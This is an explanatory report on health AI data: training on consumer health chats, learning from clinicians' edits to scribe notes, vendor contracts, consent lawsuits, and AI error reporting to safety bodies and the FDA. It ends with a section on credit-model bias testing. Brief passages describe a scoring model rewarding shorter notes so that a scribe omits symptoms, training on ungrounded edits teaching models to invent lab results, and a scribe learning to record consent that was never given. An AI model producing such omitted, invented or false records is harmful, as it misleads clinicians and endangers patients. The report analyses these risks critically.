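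Consumers were probably the larger source of health conversations for training even before November. Everyone outside the small January trial asked health questions in ordinary ChatGPT, under the ordinary setting, and the early users did the same in most of their health conversations. The November change may therefore add relatively few conversations, but they are likely to be unusually informative because they refer to laboratory results, prescriptions and past visits.

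It is harder to judge whether the models learn more from consumers than from clinicians. OpenAI does not publish the number of conversations it selects for training, and one careful correction from a pharmacist may teach a model as much as thousands of thumbs-ups. Clinicians also teach the models through the rating programme. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI receives very little training feedback from clinicians who are using its product on real patients and can see what happens next. This gap is serious because hospital work includes tasks that consumers never ask for, such as writing a discharge summary or checking a drug chart for a whole ward.

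### The arguments for and against training on consumers' conversations

OpenAI says it made the November change "to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". The reason has merit. People now bring the chatbot vague symptoms, incomplete records and questions that no physician would think to invent. If OpenAI never learns from those conversations, ChatGPT may keep making the same mistakes with the people who depend on it most. Users can turn training off, and OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. It still excludes the synced records themselves from training.

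The AI Downside objects mainly to the default and to an opt-out that doesn't cover data OpenAI has already used. Both objections are stronger for health conversations. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but conversations that quoted the data remain until the user deletes them too. Removing what a trained model has learned is harder still. The leaks that Ronaghi and colleagues found in a much smaller model show why a user might want more than a general assurance, though they don't prove that ChatGPT has the same problem.

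The setting also gives one person control over other people's information. The notice covers family health history, so a woman's conversation about her own cancer risk may include her mother's diagnosis, and her mother cannot change the setting.

Safety is a better argument for learning from these conversations than for the default. OpenAI could ask for permission when someone connects a medical record, separately from the general setting. It could also offer a third option that lets its staff use a conversation to test models but not to train them. Fewer people would agree, and those who did might differ from those who refused. But people who rate answers are already unrepresentative, and users who had knowingly agreed might be more willing to explain what went wrong.

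## Clinicians' edits to AI-written notes

OpenAI does not train on what hospital staff write in its product, but some makers of ambient scribes do learn from clinicians' corrections. An ambient scribe is software that records and transcribes a conversation between a clinician and a patient, then drafts the clinical note for the clinician to edit and sign. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows what the clinician changed before being willing to sign. Ordinary work produces thousands of these pairs without anyone having to rate the drafts. But the pairs contain protected health information (PHI), so the vendor needs the hospital's permission to reuse them, and it is often unclear what an edit means.

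### How a signed note becomes training data

The simplest way to use a pair is to train the scribe to imitate the signed note. Another is to train a separate scoring model to prefer the signed note to the draft, and then train the scribe to write notes that score well. The standard preference model turns the two scores into a probability:

P(signed note preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_signed − r_draft)))

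Here r is the score that the scoring model gives each note. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding five points to both changes nothing.

Suppose a draft says that a patient takes "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the doctor changes "one pump" to "500 mg". An untrained scoring model might give the draft 1.2 and the signed note 1.0. The difference of −0.2 gives a probability P of 0.45 that the signed note is better. Training adjusts the model to reduce −ln P, the penalty for a poor prediction. If the scores move to 0.3 for the draft and 1.8 for the signed note, P rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.20.

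The formula compares whole notes. If the doctor also shortened "right arm" to "R arm" and deleted a remark about the patient's holiday, the pair doesn't show that the dose was the important change. The scoring model has to infer that from many other pairs, and it may infer the wrong pattern. If signed notes are usually shorter than drafts, for example, the model can predict most pairs correctly by scoring shorter notes higher. A scribe trained on those scores could then start leaving out symptoms.

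### What clinicians change

The Keppra correction comes from *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, in which Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the signed notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. The sample covered 73 clinicians, 33 specialties and AI scribes from two vendors. The researchers divided the changes into 713 edits and labelled each with one or more subjects.

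| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Lay or medical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness or empathy | 3.1% |

Most edits therefore changed medical content, which makes them more promising to learn from. These figures are not error rates, however, because the team selected notes that clinicians had edited and studied the changes in the text, not the reasons for them. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" might correct an omission or add something the patient mentioned after the recording stopped. The labels were also hard to apply, and the eight people who assigned them reached only moderate agreement.

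*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians mostly deleted, merged and reframed text, and that how much they edited seemed to depend on personal style and tolerance of risk. A small group changed very little. If a doctor signs a draft unchanged, the two notes are identical and P, the probability that one is preferred over the other, is 0.5 whatever the scores are. The scoring model therefore learns nothing from her approval and learns mostly from colleagues who edit heavily.

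Clinicians also edit notes for billing reasons. American insurers pay for many visits partly according to how complex the documented decisions were, so a doctor may add that she reviewed an outside X-ray even if the draft summarised the conversation accurately. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported spending more effort on correcting errors, adding missing details and rewriting to suit their specialty's norms. A scoring model trained on their edits would learn billing practices along with good medicine.

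### When training on edits makes a model less truthful

The most direct evidence on this problem comes from *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the scribe company Abridge and two universities. They analysed 30,000 de-identified visits from a scribe in use and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit, a change the model's input did not support. These edits are often correct, as when a doctor adds a laboratory result she saw on another screen. But training a model to produce that result when it isn't in the input teaches the model to make up laboratory results.

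Real pairs of drafts and signed notes are not publicly available, so the team tested the effect on simulated pairs. Three small open models drafted hospital discharge summaries for patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston hospital dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the clinician's actual summary, and the team trained the small models on the edited versions.

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' own but less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94, another from 2.92 to 1.95 and the third from 2.32 to 2.14. When the team first removed edits that the records didn't support, the models kept much of the gain in similarity and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners reviewed summaries for ten hospital stays and judged the original model's summary better supported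 than that of the model trained on all edits in eight cases. They judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the original model's in nine.

Ten cases is a small sample, and simulated edits may differ from the edits a tired doctor makes at the end of a clinic. MIMIC-III also lacks some of the notes that the clinicians had, so some edits that look ungrounded may have been based on those notes. The basic finding is still convincing because a model can't learn to find information that it never receives.

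Filtering out personal style was harder. The AI tool that sorted the edits agreed with experts in 13 of 25 cases on whether an edit reflected one clinician's preferences or a general improvement, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

Filtering edits also conflicts with privacy. To check whether an edit is grounded in what the scribe heard, the vendor has to keep the full recording or transcript of the visit. If the vendor deletes both to protect the patient and keeps only the original and edited notes, an engineer can see that the doctor changed 50 mg to 500 mg but not whether the scribe misheard her or she changed her mind after the visit.

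### Edits as a measure of errors

In an account of its speech recognition, Nabla, another scribe company, says it uses manual edits and written feedback to detect wrongly generated content. It calls this a precise measure of performance. It also reports that after 9 million visits in 24 months and direct feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians, nobody had reported invented content as a significant issue. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because physicians can report only what they notice. It is also doubtful that edits can measure errors precisely, given the ungrounded edits that Jeong and colleagues found.

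An edit count misses errors that survive review. The review *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining errors are in notes that the preference model would treat as the better version. Omissions are especially hard to spot. If the scribe leaves out an allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the allergy is missing from both the draft and the edited note, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

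Asking physicians directly about errors avoids some of the ambiguity of edits. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians looked for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated how much harm each error could cause if left uncorrected. A developer can learn from these ratings that a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy sentence. But rating notes takes more of doctors' time than collecting their edits, and the 31 physicians rated only 356 of the 7,545 notes they produced with the scribe (4.7%).

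### What the vendor may do with the pair

A scribe vendor is normally the hospital's business associate, so it can use identifiable pairs of drafts and edited notes to fix a fault the hospital reports or to adapt drafts to one doctor's habits. Edits that reflect personal preference, such as "R arm", are most useful for adapting drafts to that doctor. To improve the product for everyone, the vendor would normally de-identify the pairs first, so its rights depend mainly on what the contract says about de-identified data.

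Abridge's *Business Associate Agreement* lets the company de-identify protected health information (PHI). The US government version of its *Master Services Agreement* adds a permanent licence to use the de-identified data to improve its services. Abridge may train models on that data only if it uses those models solely to fulfil orders under the agreement. Read plainly, this would stop Abridge from using a federal hospital's edits to train a model for private hospitals, which HIPAA alone would not do. Private hospitals may have agreed to different terms. The government version also overrides the business associate agreement on data rights, so a privacy officer who reads only the business associate agreement could miss the most important clauses.

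Microsoft sells an AI scribe called Dragon Copilot. According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's privacy white paper, the company collects clinicians' changes and the signed notes, anonymises a selection of the data within 90 days and trains its models only on the anonymised data. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* says instead that the company de-identifies "or" pseudonymises data for model improvement. The difference matters in Europe because the GDPR can still apply to pseudonymised data.

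By default, Nabla stores no audio and deletes notes after 14 days, according to its trust centre, though clinicians can choose to send feedback that may include de-identified data. According to a fact sheet on MedOne Systems' website, Nabla does not train on clients' data by default, and its training sources include de-identified client feedback and synthetic visits.

| Vendor | What it keeps | What it may train on |
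|---|---|---|
| Abridge (US government terms) | De-identified data, permanently | De-identified data, for models used only under the agreement |
| Microsoft | Audio and transcripts for up to 90 days; anonymised data for longer | Anonymised data, including clinicians' corrections |
| Nabla | No audio by default; notes for 14 days | De-identified feedback, but not client data by default |

Nabla's defaults protect patients best but give its engineers the least data to work with. If a doctor realises after three weeks that a note was wrong, Nabla may have nothing left to examine. Microsoft keeps much more evidence. This is worse for patients who later withdraw consent, because Microsoft will delete data it can still link to them but not data it has already anonymised.

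De-identification can also remove the correction itself. Microsoft's software replaces names with realistic substitutes and shifts dates by a random amount within a 45-day window, according to *How Microsoft Dragon Copilot Uses The Azure Health Data Services De-Identification Service*, a 2025 post by a Microsoft employee writing as leakassab. This keeps the notes readable, and the employee emphasises that it preserves timelines. But if the scribe misspelled a patient's name and the doctor fixed it, substituting the same false name in the draft and the corrected note would hide the mistake. In the Irvine sample, 8.8% of edits concerned names, ages or other personal details.

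Contracts can also prevent hospitals from sharing what they learn. Abridge's government agreement forbids customers from publishing or disclosing "any benchmarking or evaluation" of its services to third parties. A separate clause allows studies meant for publication, but the customer must notify Abridge when a study begins and send it a draft at least five days before submission. Abridge's terms for individual clinicians also ban publishing test results without its consent. Under terms like these, a hospital might have to ask the vendor before giving another hospital even a general warning that HIPAA allows. Guo and colleagues called the Irvine scribes "Vendor A" and "Vendor B" to preserve contractual and institutional confidentiality, so a hospital choosing a scribe cannot tell which results apply to which product.

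### Consent to the recording

A vendor can comply with HIPAA and still depend on a recording that broke state law. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. Jose Saucedo, a patient, sued the San Diego health system Sharp HealthCare in state court in late November 2025. He alleges that a Sharp clinic used Abridge's app to record his July appointment without his consent and that he found out by reading his medical notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

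The complaint also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had consented (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). According to the complaint, the scribe would not be an issue if Sharp had asked patients for consent (HealthExec, *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent*). These are allegations in a proposed class action, not findings by a court. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. TechTarget reports that in April 2026, patients brought a similar proposed class action in federal court against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems that used Abridge.

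Saucedo's lawsuit cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. If a court awarded that amount for each of 10,000 recorded visits, the total would be $50 million. Vendors make their customers responsible for getting consent. Abridge's government agreement requires the customer to obtain any legally necessary consent, and Microsoft's trial terms also require the customer to keep evidence of consent and produce it on request.

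De-identifying a recording made without consent does not supply the missing consent, and a vendor may struggle to separate such recordings from the rest of its training data. If the allegation about false documentation is true, a signed note can also contain a statement that the clinician never checked. An AI scribe trained on enough of those notes could learn to write that the patient agreed to the recording whether or not anyone had asked.

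When patients are properly asked for consent, those discussing addiction or violence at home may be more likely to refuse, which would leave the vendor with fewer of those conversations to learn from. Microsoft suggests that a clinician can dictate a summary after the visit if the patient prefers not to be recorded. The clinician still gets a draft to correct, but the recording contains only the clinician's account, so the vendor cannot use it to check whether a scribe would have misunderstood the patient.

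### Who may rate the records

Vendors also hire people to read de-identified conversations and notes and judge the model's work. Nuance's *Sub-processor list* (2025) names two companies, iMerit and Centific, that summarised conversations and annotated data for research on Microsoft's scribe, formerly called DAX Copilot. Their listed locations for American data included the United States and India.

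A national security rule now limits where American vendors can find such workers. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits some data transactions and restricts others with "countries of concern" and people or companies linked to them. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and the department began enforcing it on 8 July, according to Epstein Becker Green's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers*.

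This rule covers health data even after de-identification has taken it outside HIPAA. Crowell & Moring pointed this out when the rule was still a proposal, and the final version also covers de-identified data. The rule applies to collections of health data on more than 10,000 people in the United States. The 30,000 visits that Jeong and colleagues analysed could include more than 10,000 patients, depending on how many came more than once.

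Suppose a vendor wants doctors in Shanghai to rate notes from visits conducted in Mandarin. Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) lists vendor and employment agreements as restricted transactions, which the vendor may make only if it meets federal security requirements. Those include controls on the data itself, which may conflict with letting a rater read whole notes. The vendor could instead hire Mandarin-speaking doctors in California or Taiwan, because the rule depends mainly on where people live and who employs them, not on their nationality or language. These doctors would probably cost more, so the vendor might have fewer notes rated.

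The rule does not generally prevent a vendor from using raters in India, unless, for example, a Chinese company owns at least half of the firm that employs them. The vendor therefore has to check who owns its annotation contractors as well as where their staff work, even when the notes no longer identify anyone.

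## Reporting AI failures to safety organisations and the FDA

A hospital that finds a harmful AI error can usually study it without asking the patient, because HIPAA counts quality review as health care operations. But the company that can fix the software, other hospitals that use it and the public may also need to know. If the hospital reports the error to a patient safety organisation, US law keeps the report confidential. If the tool is a medical device, HIPAA lets the hospital send the patient's details to the company responsible for the device, and a short account may appear in a public FDA database. Scribes and general chatbots are mostly not devices, so for these tools the hospital depends on its contract with the vendor.

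### What a patient safety organisation keeps confidential

Congress created patient safety organisations (PSOs) in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. According to Health Information & the Law, a PSO is a public or private body that has certified to HHS that it can carry out eight activities, including analysing reports and spreading recommendations. Hospitals report to PSOs voluntarily. HIPAA treats a PSO as the hospital's business associate, so hospitals may identify patients in their reports.

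The legal term "patient safety work product" covers both the material a hospital prepares for a PSO and the PSO's own analysis. This material is privileged under the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections*, so courts and agencies generally can't obtain it by subpoena. It is also confidential, and anyone holding it may disclose it only in very limited situations, according to HHS's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*. The protection generally continues after a permitted disclosure, so the recipient must keep the material confidential too.

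HHS argues that these rules let providers report and examine mistakes without fear of increased liability. Suppose the man in the linezolid example had developed serotonin syndrome. The nurse might tell the PSO that the doctor had accepted the assistant's answer without checking for recently stopped drugs. She would probably be less frank if the man's lawyer could read her report.

The patient's chart is not patient safety work product, so his lawyer can still request it, and the hospital can send it to the vendor if their contract allows it. But the chart doesn't explain the error. If the safety committee's analysis for the patient safety organisation (PSO) found that the software passes only active prescriptions to the model, the confidentiality rules cover that analysis.

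The hospital still has ways to share the finding. It may disclose work product if every provider identified in it agrees, or if the material identifies nobody. The U.S. Code also exempts material that neither assesses an identifiable provider's care nor describes what that provider did. A bare statement that the assistant ignores stopped prescriptions should qualify. Under HHS regulations, a PSO may also send the case to another hospital that reports to it, after removing direct identifiers of patients and providers. Dates can stay, so the second hospital could see the 11-day gap. All of this sharing is voluntary, however, and a hospital worried about a lawsuit has good reason to decline.

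### The 2025 guidance and the reports that followed

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is voluntary guidance published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. It recommends that hospitals treat AI failures like other patient safety events. They should record each one internally and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to a patient safety organisation (PSO) or similar body, which can look for patterns without revealing which hospital reported each failure. If the tool is a regulated device, they should also use the FDA's reporting channels. The guidance also recommends that hospitals set up a process for reporting errors to vendors, so it does not rely on PSOs to do that.

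The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) present voluntary reporting as a way to learn from failures without new regulation that might stifle innovation. But de-identified reports may not include enough detail to reproduce an error, and the law allows hospitals to send patient safety organisations much more.

There is little sign that many reports have followed. The guidance cites CHAI's planned Health AI Registry as an example of voluntary reporting, but CHAI's *Building Trust Together* describes a public registry that supports model cards, which are short descriptions of how a model works and how its developers tested it. According to CHAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), anyone can see submissions, so the registry is unsuitable for confidential reports. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification in responsible AI use, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission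 Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) found "very few" reports in the state's database that described AI as a cause. In most of the reports it sampled, AI had helped prevent or detect a problem, such as by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. In one of the exceptions, a new monitoring program sent staff so many notifications that they reportedly took longer to identify an urgent finding.

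The low number doesn't show that AI errors are rare. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority points out that staff may not know a product uses AI, or may not mention it in their report. MedStar, an American health system, lets staff flag AI as a possible cause. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, MedStar safety expert Raj Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely see the AI tools involved, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). In some health systems, a specialist therefore reviews every report that might involve AI.

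In August 2026 the patient safety nonprofit ECRI said that no central body in health care tracked how often AI tools gave wrong answers or how often those answers reached patients. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety, quality or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. ECRI and its partner run a patient safety organisation that has collected more than 8 million safety reports of all kinds, but the announcement doesn't include the number involving AI.

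### When a hospital can send the case to the manufacturer

HIPAA has a separate exception for products that the FDA regulates. A hospital may disclose PHI without the patient's permission to a company responsible for such a product, for purposes related to its quality, safety or effectiveness. These purposes include collecting reports of adverse events, arranging recalls and repairs, and monitoring the product after it goes on sale. The hospital must limit what it sends to the minimum necessary and record the disclosure so that it can tell the patient about it on request.

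This exception avoids much of the difficulty business associates have in using one hospital's record to improve a product for everyone, because its purpose is to keep the product safe wherever people use it. If the linezolid assistant were a device, its manufacturer could keep the 11-day gap, rerun the case on each new version and send the fix to every customer. It is less clear whether the manufacturer could also train the model on the record, though a model's accuracy seems closely related to its effectiveness.

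When a hospital gives a patient's record to a device manufacturer, the patient loses some protection, because HIPAA generally doesn't bind the manufacturer. The rules on patient safety organisations (PSOs) contain an exception similar to HIPAA's. They let a hospital disclose patient safety work product about an FDA-regulated product to the FDA or to a company that must report to the agency. A manufacturer could therefore receive both the patient's record and the safety committee's analysis.

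### Which AI tools count as devices

Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's marketing helps establish that intention. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) gives the example of an AI system marketed as able to detect irregular heart rhythms, which would probably be a device.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts from FDA regulation some software that helps health care professionals make decisions. The software must work with medical information, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, without relying mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. As EPIC notes, the FDA can still regulate otherwise exempt software if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. In guidance revised in January 2026,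 the FDA took a lighter approach to some software that gives clinicians a single recommendation.

| Tool | Likely status | How the company can get a failure case from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for tumours on scans | Device | HIPAA's FDA exception |
| Assistant that advises doctors and shows its reasons | Often exempt | Contract with the hospital |
| Ambient scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not a device | Contract with the hospital |
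| General chatbot not marketed for diagnosis or treatment | Usually not a device | Contract with the hospital |

The linezolid assistant shows a weakness in the exemption. If it had listed the medicines it checked so that the doctor could review its answer, fluoxetine would have been missing from the list, and reviewing it would have reinforced the mistake. The assistant might still qualify for the exemption, and the vendor would then lose the easiest legal way to obtain the case.

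Joyce and colleagues report that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some outside any federal regulation. In ECRI's survey, ambient scribes were the AI tools respondents encountered most often (37%). If a scribe that doesn't count as a medical device repeatedly leaves out allergies, its vendor has no duty to report this to the FDA.

### What the FDA's database shows

Device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They can't avoid these duties by reporting to a patient safety organisation (PSO) instead. The FDA publishes reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

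*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). Their makers may have reported problems more diligently, so the high counts don't mean that these products were the most dangerous.

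Other counts cover different years and lists of devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found more than 1,460 events from 2015 to 2024, of which 7.8% were injuries. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

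Many of the reports may have little to do with AI. Only 115 of the 1,401 that Reuters counted (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 events, 82% of which involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed. An algorithm can work as designed and still give a dangerous answer if it receives a bad scan or an incomplete medication list.

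Babic and colleagues found that reports on AI devices were missing basic facts more often than reports on devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the paper's own counts give 65%. These figures don't directly measure how many reports contain too little information, because a report can have every field filled in and still not explain the error.

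For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for problems with 903 AI devices. They found reports or notices for 77 devices, and 18 of these (23%) had at least one problem coded as "insufficient information". More worryingly, they found none for 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled. The search may have missed some reports or notices because it relied on product and company names, but the public record evidently gave little warning of many recalls.

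Privacy law doesn't explain most of these gaps. HIPAA allows hospitals to give manufacturers the relevant patient details, and it doesn't stop anyone from recording a reporter's occupation. In one case that Babic and colleagues describe, the maker of a glucose monitor couldn't investigate because the user refused to help. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail and that it redacts them to protect trade secrets. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one event, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

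The categories can also mislead. MAUDE listed two deaths among the 943 reports, but both reports described the death as unrelated to the device. The TruDi system guides surgeons' instruments during sinus operations. Before its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By late 2025, the FDA had received at least 100 more reports. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Nobody can tell from the reports whether TruDi became more dangerous without knowing how many operations used it before and after the change.

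Some AI errors can't be detected from a report about one patient. A model that gives a healthy person an 80% chance of having a disease isn't necessarily wrong, but it clearly is if it gives the same figure to 100 people and only 30 have the disease. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on significant changes to a model's training data or conditions of use.

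Frequent software updates make old reports harder to interpret. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a finding that 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. If a report doesn't give the version, an engineer may spend days looking for a fault that an update has already removed. Researchers who look abroad for more cases also have trouble identifying AI devices. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulatory databases and found that most didn't label them.

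### Whether confidentiality helps or hides failures

The argument for confidentiality is strongest inside the hospital, where staff may have to admit their own mistakes. The 8 million reports ECRI and its partner have collected suggest that hospitals will use a confidential system on a large scale, though they might have made some of those reports without confidentiality. MAUDE is public, and many of its entries explain very little, so making reports public is evidently not enough to make them good.

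The argument against confidentiality is stronger for software than for most medical mistakes, because the same fault can affect every hospital that uses the product. Suppose 50 hospitals use the linezolid assistant and each notices one such error a year. A single hospital may dismiss its error as a fluke, while a PSO with all 50 reports would see a pattern. But the hospitals may report to different PSOs, and their reports may not name the product.

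ECRI also runs a confidential Problem Reporting Network, which it expanded in August 2026 to cover AI errors explicitly. Its experts investigate each report and send hazard reports to manufacturers, providers and regulators when they find a safety risk. A hospital can therefore report a fault in confidence, and the information can still reach the people who could correct it. Vendors' contracts may be a bigger obstacle, since some restrict what customers may tell others about how well the product works.

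A sensible compromise would be to protect what staff say about their own and colleagues' mistakes, but share the product's name, version and the kind of input that caused the error. If only one or two hospitals use a product, naming it could reveal who reported the problem, so the PSO might need the hospital's permission first.

The vendor would still need a case to test. An invented chart may be enough if the hospital already understands the fault, but otherwise the vendor will need the real chart.

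## Testing credit models for bias without data on race

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI tool works worse for Black patients can often look up patients' race in their records. An American bank usually can't do the same for its credit card model, because an anti-discrimination rule forbids it to ask applicants their race. Banks instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. In other respects, they can share records with model testers more freely than hospitals can. The European Union's AI Act now expressly allows organisations to use sensitive data to look for bias, under strict conditions that also apply to medical models.

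### What financial privacy law lets a bank share

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) is the main US privacy law for banks and other companies that sell financial products to consumers. Its privacy rules cover what customers write on an application, their transactions and the fact that they are customers.

These rules mainly restrict disclosure to outside companies, so they don't stop a bank's own staff from testing a model on every account it holds. A bank generally has to tell customers and let them opt out before giving their information to an unaffiliated company. HIPAA has the opposite default, since a hospital needs the patient's authorisation unless an exception applies.

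GLBA also has exceptions to the opt-out. A bank may send records to a service provider, such as a model vendor or independent tester, if the bank has given customers a privacy notice and the contract limits the provider to the job it was hired for. A vendor that receives loan records this way can't freely use them to improve a credit model it sells to other banks. Another exception lets banks share information to prevent fraud, so a company could plausibly pool transactions from many banks to train a fraud model for all of them.

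| Use of identifiable records | Bank under GLBA | Hospital under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff test a model | Not restricted | Allowed for quality review, within the minimum necessary rule |
| A contractor tests the model | Allowed with a privacy notice and a contract limiting use | Allowed with a business associate agreement, within the minimum necessary rule |
| Several institutions pool records | Allowed to prevent fraud | Allowed for analyses of their health care operations |
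| A university publishes a study | Generally requires notice and a chance to opt out | Requires authorisation, a waiver or a limited data set |

GLBA has no general exception for academic research, but a bank can share data without offering customers an opt-out if it removes personal identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers. Exact dates can stay, so a tester can still see how many days passed between a missed payment and the next loan application. This standard is much looser than HIPAA's, which lists 18 identifiers, and it may protect people less, because a year of dated purchases could identify someone without a name. Some states are stricter. California requires customers' consent for many disclosures that GLBA allows unless they opt out.

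### The bar on asking about race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin and other characteristics in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes Regulation B, which implements the act. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies.

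The ban on collecting applicants' race makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate openly, but it does less to prevent a model from discriminating. A model with no data on race can still lower the scores of people who live in certain neighbourhoods or have short credit histories. If those features are more common in one racial group, the model may reject more of that group's members, including some who would have repaid. To check whether this is happening, the lender needs the data on race that it was not allowed to collect.

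Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders must ask mortgage applicants about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor lenders. Researchers can then use the answers to compare applicants with similar finances. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites evidence that lenders rejected mortgage applicants of colour more often than White applicants in 2023, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Nobody can make the same comparison directly for most credit cards or car loans.

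Small-business loans are due to become another exception. From 1 January 2028, a rule the CFPB revised in 2026 will generally require larger lenders to ask about the race, ethnicity and sex of a business's main owners.

A lender may also ask any applicant about race as part of a "self-test" of its compliance with ECOA. It must explain that answering is optional, that it is monitoring its own compliance, and that the law forbids it to discriminate on the basis of the answer. Some applicants will refuse, and those who suspect discrimination may be especially reluctant. If those who refuse differ from those who answer, the test will measure the gap between racial groups inaccurately.

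The results of a self-test are privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, much as US law protects hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations. But a self-test has to produce new information. Analysing existing loan files doesn't qualify, so a bank that estimates race from surnames and addresses it already holds can't claim the privilege. A plaintiff might therefore be able to obtain the analysis.

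### The 2026 rule and the lawsuits against it

Until July 2026, Regulation B gave lenders a strong reason to look for bias they hadn't intended. It recognised "disparate impact", under which a neutral practice could break the law if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no adequate business justification. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation, and it did so in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July.

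The legal dispute is over whether Congress meant in 1976 to allow disparate-impact claims under ECOA. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ECOA lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on to allow such claims under other laws. The Court has never decided the question for ECOA. Supporters of the old rule can point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB acknowledges this history but gives more weight to the text.

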